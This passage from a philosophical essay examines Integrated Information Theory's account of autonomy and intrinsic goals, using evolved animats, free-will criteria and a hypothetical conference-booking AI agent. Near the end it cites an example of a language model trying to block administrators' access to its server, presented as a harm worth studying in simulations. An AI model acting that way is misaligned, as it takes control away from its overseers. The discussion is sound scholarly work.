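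A system can therefore meet either part of the definition without meeting the other. The measure also doesn't fully match the definition, because it counts causes as "internal" if they are hidden elements, which an experimenter has labelled in advance, whether or not they lie inside the causal border. In the network with Φ = 0, the high internal share shows only that the causes lay between the sensors and the motors. On Albantakis's own criterion, this network contains no whole, so the causes could not lie within an agent. In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues later went further and denied that anything but such a whole can truly cause. A measure that fitted the definition would count only causes inside the border and would give this network a score of zero.

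Albantakis concludes that two systems with the same behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. Someone who judges autonomy by behaviour, as Dennett judges goals, could reply that a measure which varies among equally capable agents is measuring something other than autonomy. The choice of measure matters because different measures would rank these agents differently.

### Whether memory counts

The observational measure comes from a 2008 proposal by Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, who held that an autonomous system must not be under the control of its environment. In their formula, V is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and m the number of past steps taken into account:

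A_m = H(V_t | E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}) − H(V_t | V_{t−1}, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m})

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's present state given the last m states of the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains given the system's own previous state as well. The difference is how much the system contributes beyond the recent history of its environment. Albantakis used sensor states in place of the environment and looked back four steps.

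The one bit that she found in the harder conditions probably records which symbol means "left" in the current trial. The agent got that information from its environment more than four steps earlier. With a larger m, the measure would include the step when the information arrived, and the bit might disappear. Whether the agent has any autonomy of this kind then depends on how far back the investigator looks.

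Albantakis grants that discounting the history of the environment makes intuitive sense, but she objects that, with a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise in the system's elements. An agent that never made a random move would then have no autonomy, however much it relied on what it had learned. She argues that memory frees a system "from the immediacy of the environment" and should not be discounted altogether, though discounting it may make sense for particular aspects of autonomy.

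Her argument is persuasive against a measure that rewards noise, but it makes the stronger wording of the definition hard to satisfy. The animats are deterministic, so if Juel and colleagues had traced every causal chain back without a limit, they would have reached the sensors or the brain's state at the start of the trial. No action originates within such an animat in the sense of having no earlier causes outside it. The weaker wording in Albantakis's slides avoids this problem, and she describes the best Task 4 animat there as "partially autonomous due to memory". On that reading, being caused from within is a matter of degree and depends on how far back one looks.

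### Borders that the agents do not maintain

The definition also requires an agent's borders to be stable and self-maintained. A border can shift or vanish as a system's state changes, because Φ depends on that state. The slides cite a model of the cell cycle in fission yeast, in which the same set of elements has the highest Φ in every state of the cycle. A reduced network with the same function does not form a stable entity. This is evidence that stable borders are possible and that they depend on more than a system's function.

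A system can have a stable border without maintaining it. The simulation keeps the animats' borders in place. Their wiring does not change during their lives, and nothing they do keeps their elements working. An animat that misses every block loses its chance of leaving offspring, but its brain stays intact until the trial ends.

Biological accounts of agency treat this as a serious omission. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) list eight criteria that together would justify saying that an organism as a whole causes its actions. One is thermodynamic autonomy. A cell has a physical boundary and does work to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings, and they argue that without this there would be no distinct thing to act. Another is persistence. Unlike rocks, living things persist by constantly rebuilding the processes that hold them together. A third is activity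 that starts inside the organism rather than in response to a stimulus.

Their example of a bacterium shows how maintenance affects action. A bacterium swims towards food using a well-understood chemical pathway from its receptors to its flagellum. But its metabolic state constantly modulates that pathway, so the same external chemical can lead to different movements. The processes that keep the cell alive are therefore among the causes of what it does. An animat also has internal states that alter its response to a block, but none of them is involved in keeping it in existence.

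Potter and Mitchell say that IIT's measures fit their criterion of integration, but that no single quantity can capture agency, because a system may do well on some criteria and badly on others. The network with Φ = 0 and a high internal share of causes is a small example of this. Some of their criteria are open to dispute. For example, they require some indeterminacy at the lowest level, which would disqualify every animat whose gates follow fixed rules, even one that maintained itself.

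Albantakis acknowledges that, because the agents' brains evolve across generations but stay fixed within each one, her comparison "does not address issues related to constitutive self-generation, self-maintenance, metabolism, or autopoiesis" (a system's continual production of its own components). She adds that some of the measures could be applied to models of the processes by which an organism maintains itself. Such a model would have to include those processes among its elements, so that a failure to maintain the border would change the causal structure. This can't be tested with the animats. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that they used the word "agent" for a set of elements chosen in advance, and that a stricter definition would have to determine which of those elements constitute the agent.

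## What a goal of its own would require, and whether AI systems have one

An animat could have and even maintain a stable border without wanting anything. For Albantakis, causal autonomy is only a precondition for intrinsic goals, which "certainly require an enormous amount of mechanisms". The integrated animat has at most three mechanisms. She leaves open how many a goal would need, which structure would suffice, and which environments would favour that structure's evolution.

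A large number of mechanisms would not be enough either, since they might all concern something other than a goal, such as where things are. IIT researchers have models of a few kinds of experience. In her 2025 chapter on toy models, Albantakis describes how they trace the sense that space is extended to grids of elements without a preferred direction, and the sense that time flows to grids that have a preferred direction. A model of a goal would have to trace the experience of wanting something to a particular arrangement of elements in the same way.

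### Alternatives, reasons, decision and control

Tononi and colleagues partly provide such an account in their essay on free will. Tononi wrote the draft, and Albantakis contributed to the method and the revisions. They argue that a person needs four things besides consciousness to act freely.

The person must envision alternatives. A driver absorbed in music on an empty highway is conscious and in control of the car, but has no choice in mind until they wonder whether to turn off for a snack. The person must also weigh reasons, and someone so thoroughly indoctrinated that they pick an answer automatically does not. The decision must be the person's own, unlike one triggered by a magnetic pulse. Finally, the person must be able to carry out the decision. Someone who resolves to stop drinking and then gives in to an overwhelming urge lacks this control.

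In IIT, each of these is part of the cause-effect structure that makes up the person's experience at that moment. An alternative exists if the person is aware of it, even if physics allows only one future. Goals are also part of this structure, because Tononi and colleagues list them, along with values and reasons, among the things people can be conscious of.

The account therefore specifies where a goal would be, but not what would make a structure a goal rather than, say, a belief. Tononi and colleagues say only that reasons probably correspond to very complex structures. Their list also requires more than having a goal. A thirsty dog presumably wants water without comparing its reasons for drinking, and Tononi and colleagues explicitly set aside extreme hunger and thirst as poor examples of free will. The simplest system with a goal must lie somewhere between the animat and a person who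 deliberates, and the list doesn't help identify it.

According to Tononi and colleagues, a reason or a value comes into existence when somebody consciously thinks it and vanishes when it stops contributing to the experience. If goals are tied to experience in this way, a medical student in dreamless sleep has no goal of becoming a doctor, although most people would say that the student still has it. The brain connections that will bring the thought back in the morning persist, but on this account they are not themselves a goal.

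### Causes that exist only for an observer

The same essay makes the stronger claim that only something that exists for itself can properly cause anything. If a person decides to raise a hand, the chain of causes starts within the whole that supports the person's experience. If a burst of activity in the spinal cord raises the hand of someone deeply asleep, the chain starts in many tiny entities, and no agent causes the movement.

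This seems to conflict with the earlier method, which assigned causes in any network of logic gates, including the animats with Φ = 0. Tononi and colleagues keep the method but distinguish two kinds of result. If a rock rolls down a hill into an empty car, the analysis can identify the rock as the cause of the damage, but they call it an extrinsic cause because neither the rock nor the car exists for itself. The numbers in the animat studies stay the same, but their interpretation changes. A reader who rejects IIT's idea of existence can therefore use the calculations without accepting that interpretation.

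Tononi and colleagues also expect the strength of a cause to rise with the Φ of the entity where it starts. The comparison of 97 agents gives this little support, since the internal share of causes did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy. But the comparison is not a direct test, because the share does not measure total strength. Tononi and colleagues propose a better test, in which people would make the same hand movement as a reflex, after a magnetic pulse to the brain, on a spontaneous urge, or to choose a charity for a donation. They predict that the cause will lie within the conscious whole only in the last two cases, and that it will be strongest for the donation.

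### The argument about AI

Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, apply this way of thinking to artificial systems, which they expect to behave more and more like people consciously pursuing goals. They start by requiring that true goals mean something to the agent itself. Anyone who shares Dennett's predictive view of goals will reject that requirement.

They then argue that meaning lies in the system's intrinsic causal structure. Their example is a blank screen with a single dot. A person and a camera system can both locate the dot and fixate on it, but the person also experiences an extended space around it, full of other places. If nothing inside the camera system could account for such an experience, its accurate aim is no reason to think it has one. The example makes it plausible that a system can do a task without the experience a person has while doing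 it. The further claim that causal structure supplies the experience comes from IIT.

The argument next relies on the fact that systems with different structures can behave in the same way, which is also the basis of the unfolding argument against IIT. Albantakis and Tononi support this with a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes. In their presentation of IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues add three networks that also go through equivalent sequences of internal states. Like Tanabe's two networks, these three do not form the same wholes.

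If these steps hold, purposeful behaviour is not enough to show that a system has goals of its own. But the steps do not show that AI systems lack such goals, since people behave purposefully too. To conclude that AI systems lack them, one also needs a claim about hardware. Albantakis and Tononi acknowledge that digital computers are not strictly feedforward, but they think a computer's modular design would probably keep it from forming one causal entity. It would instead break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. In their view, a simulation cannot make up for this because it is virtual and has no causal structure of its own. They extend the conclusion to computers that simulate a person's neural activity in extraordinary detail.

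The argument depends on a computer's causal structure, not on what it is made of. Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person, and their argument would then allow it to have goals. Two machines could therefore run the same AI model and only one of them have goals, and no test of the model's answers would reveal which.

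Better AI would not change this conclusion either. In 2025, Albantakis wrote that more sophisticated artificial systems will not settle whether systems that function alike also have similar experiences. She thinks the answer depends on which theory better explains human consciousness.

### An agent that keeps notes

The 2021 argument is about computers in general, so applying it to a present-day AI agent takes some interpretation. Suppose a company asks an agent built on a language model to find a venue for a conference. The model produces text one small piece at a time, using the text so far as input for each new piece. The agent also saves notes, such as "the client refused Tuesday", and reads them days later. It lists three venues, compares their prices, picks one and sends the booking. An observer reading the log could find alternatives, reasons, a decision and control in it.

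The agent also seems to have the feedback that the cascade of switches lacked. Signals run one way during each pass through the model, but the output becomes input for the next pass, and the notes preserve information from earlier ones. Part of this loop runs through the outside world, as when the agent emails a venue and reads the reply. Every animat has such a loop, since moving changes what its sensors detect next, but this loop does not give the feedforward animat a border. But if the notes stay inside the computer, they physically affect what happens later and might in principle join the computer's parts into a whole.

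A much smaller computer shows why a loop in software does not settle whether an AI system has a goal of its own. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), which Albantakis co-wrote, compares simple networks with a basic stored-program computer that simulates them. In an example that Tononi and colleagues describe, a computer with 117 logic gates does everything that a network with four gates does. The four gates form a single whole, but the computer as a whole has no integrated information. Small parts of it, such as the memory registers and the clock, do have some, but their causal structures are trivial and stay the same whichever network the computer simulates.

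The feedback among the four gates therefore does not carry over to the computer that imitates it. IIT's test applies to physical units, and a group of elements can count as one unit only if the group is irreducible. The note about Tuesday occupies many memory cells. If those cells do not act on one another, the note is not a unit, even though it affects the agent's next email. A diagram of the agent's program would show a loop between the model and its notes, but the boxes in the diagram need not correspond to units in IIT's sense.

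On this reading, the notes help cause the booking in the same sense that the rock damages the car. The agent has memory and acts on it, but there is no whole that could have the goal of finding a conference venue. The hardware may contain tiny wholes, but their structure would be unrelated to that goal.

### A verdict based on architecture

Nobody can check this verdict by calculating Φ for the machine. As Albantakis explains, the numbers of possible states, candidate sets and ways to cut them all grow exponentially with the size of the system. Four on-off gates have 16 states, and 117 gates have about 1.7 × 10³⁵. Showing that a particular set is not a whole can be much easier, since a single cut that loses nothing is enough, but finding which parts of a large machine do form wholes, and how integrated they are, requires the full comparison.

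The case against real computers therefore rests on their architecture. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, already suspected that a computer would break down into many tiny wholes, because each element in a digital circuit receives signals from and sends them to few others. Tononi and colleagues now say the result for the 117-gate computer does not depend on the size of the computer or of the system it simulates. They leave aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons.

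Albantakis defends generalising from small networks to large systems with the same type of architecture, and evidence from the brain gives this some support. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but its wiring is modular and mostly feedforward, so IIT implies that it should not contribute to experience. People can indeed lose it without any direct effect on their consciousness. However, this evidence is about consciousness in brains rather than goals in artificial systems. Generalising from 117 gates to a data centre is still an extrapolation, and Albantakis and Tononi are right to say only that a computer would "likely" break into parts.

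### Accounts that could count the agent in

Kanai and Ma (2026) also accept that behaviour is not enough. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, they defend the view that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs, provided that these are real features of its own causal organisation. They agree with IIT that the relevant structure must be intrinsic, but they object to starting from a computer's hardware elements. They argue that treating those elements as the units is itself an outsider's choice, because combinations of elements might better show the system's own organisation. IIT already allows some groupings, as the analysis of the 72-gate animat shows, so the disagreement is partly about which groupings qualify.

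Their other disagreement matters more for the agent. Under IIT, a system can be conscious only at the scale where integration is highest, whereas Kanai and Ma allow that it could be conscious at several scales at once. On their view, tiny wholes in the hardware would not rule out a larger organisation in the software. An investigator would test whether such an organisation is real by changing the system's internal states and observing the effects. For example, replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" in the agent's notes should change its later plans. A giant table of stored answers could match the agent's behaviour and still fail this test, because it lacks the internal steps that produce that behaviour in the agent.

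Passing this test would show that the notes are a working part of the agent, but not that the agent is conscious. Kanai and Ma do not claim that any current digital system has the right organisation. Their argument is about consciousness, so it bears on goals only if Albantakis and Tononi are right that true goals require consciousness.

Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. One is the sophistication of a system's mechanisms for representing goals and working out how to achieve them. Shea adds another, the mechanisms that keep the system from undermining itself. A person at a buffet may want both to eat and to keep the respect of friends, and has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. Otherwise one action will undo what the last one achieved, however well the person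 plans each one. Shea thinks this danger grows as a system's ways of choosing actions become more complex.

The conference agent could have some agency by this standard. If it is told to save money and impress the guests, an investigator could look for internal representations of both aims and check whether it trades them off consistently. Shea and Albantakis both ask for unity, but of different kinds. A feedforward system could balance its aims perfectly and still have Φ = 0. People often act incoherently, even though IIT regards them as highly integrated. Shea's dimensions are easier to investigate in present AI systems, and engineers can improve a system along them through design or training. However, these dimensions leave open whether the aims mean anything to the system.

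Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states. One approach they criticise credits a mouse with the goal of getting cheese to the extent that this assumption predicts its movements. But the mouse may move the same way whether it wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only an end to its hunger. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' weights to classifiers, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network had learned. This is limited evidence that the networks contained no trace of the task, since other methods might find one.

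Their scepticism supports Albantakis's objection to decoders, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They propose that goals need not be intrinsic to agents, and that the environment partly defines what an agent's goals are. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. If a goal consists entirely of internal structure, as in IIT, the mouse's goal would presumably be to find something yellow, and only an observer would describe it as finding cheese. Albantakis could accept this, but intrinsic goals would then be less like the goals people usually ascribe to one another.

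### Prediction, harm and responsibility

Denying that an AI system has goals of its own does not make its behaviour harder to predict. Tononi and colleagues illustrate the difference between prediction and causation with two identical rows of dominoes that start to fall at the same moment. Each domino's fall can be used to predict the next fall in both rows, but it causes only the next fall in its own row. Similarly, a good enough model of how a system's units respond to their inputs will predict what the system does next, whether or not the system exists for itself. For a conference agent, assuming that it is trying to stay within the budget may be the most practical way to predict its behaviour.

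The possible harm is also the same whether or not the model wants anything. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its server. If it succeeds, the administrators lose control of the server in either case. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying such behaviour in realistic simulations, where researchers can observe how persistently a system acts without first deciding whether it has intentions. The value of this method depends on how closely the simulation matches real use.

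Tononi and colleagues draw only one direct practical conclusion, which is about responsibility. They hold that digital computers as currently built cannot be responsible for anything, and that this has important legal implications for how people build and operate them. But they also say that groups and societies exist only for observers, and the same reasoning would presumably cover companies. Courts still hold companies liable, so they would not need to settle whether an AI system exists for itself before deciding who pays for the damage it does.
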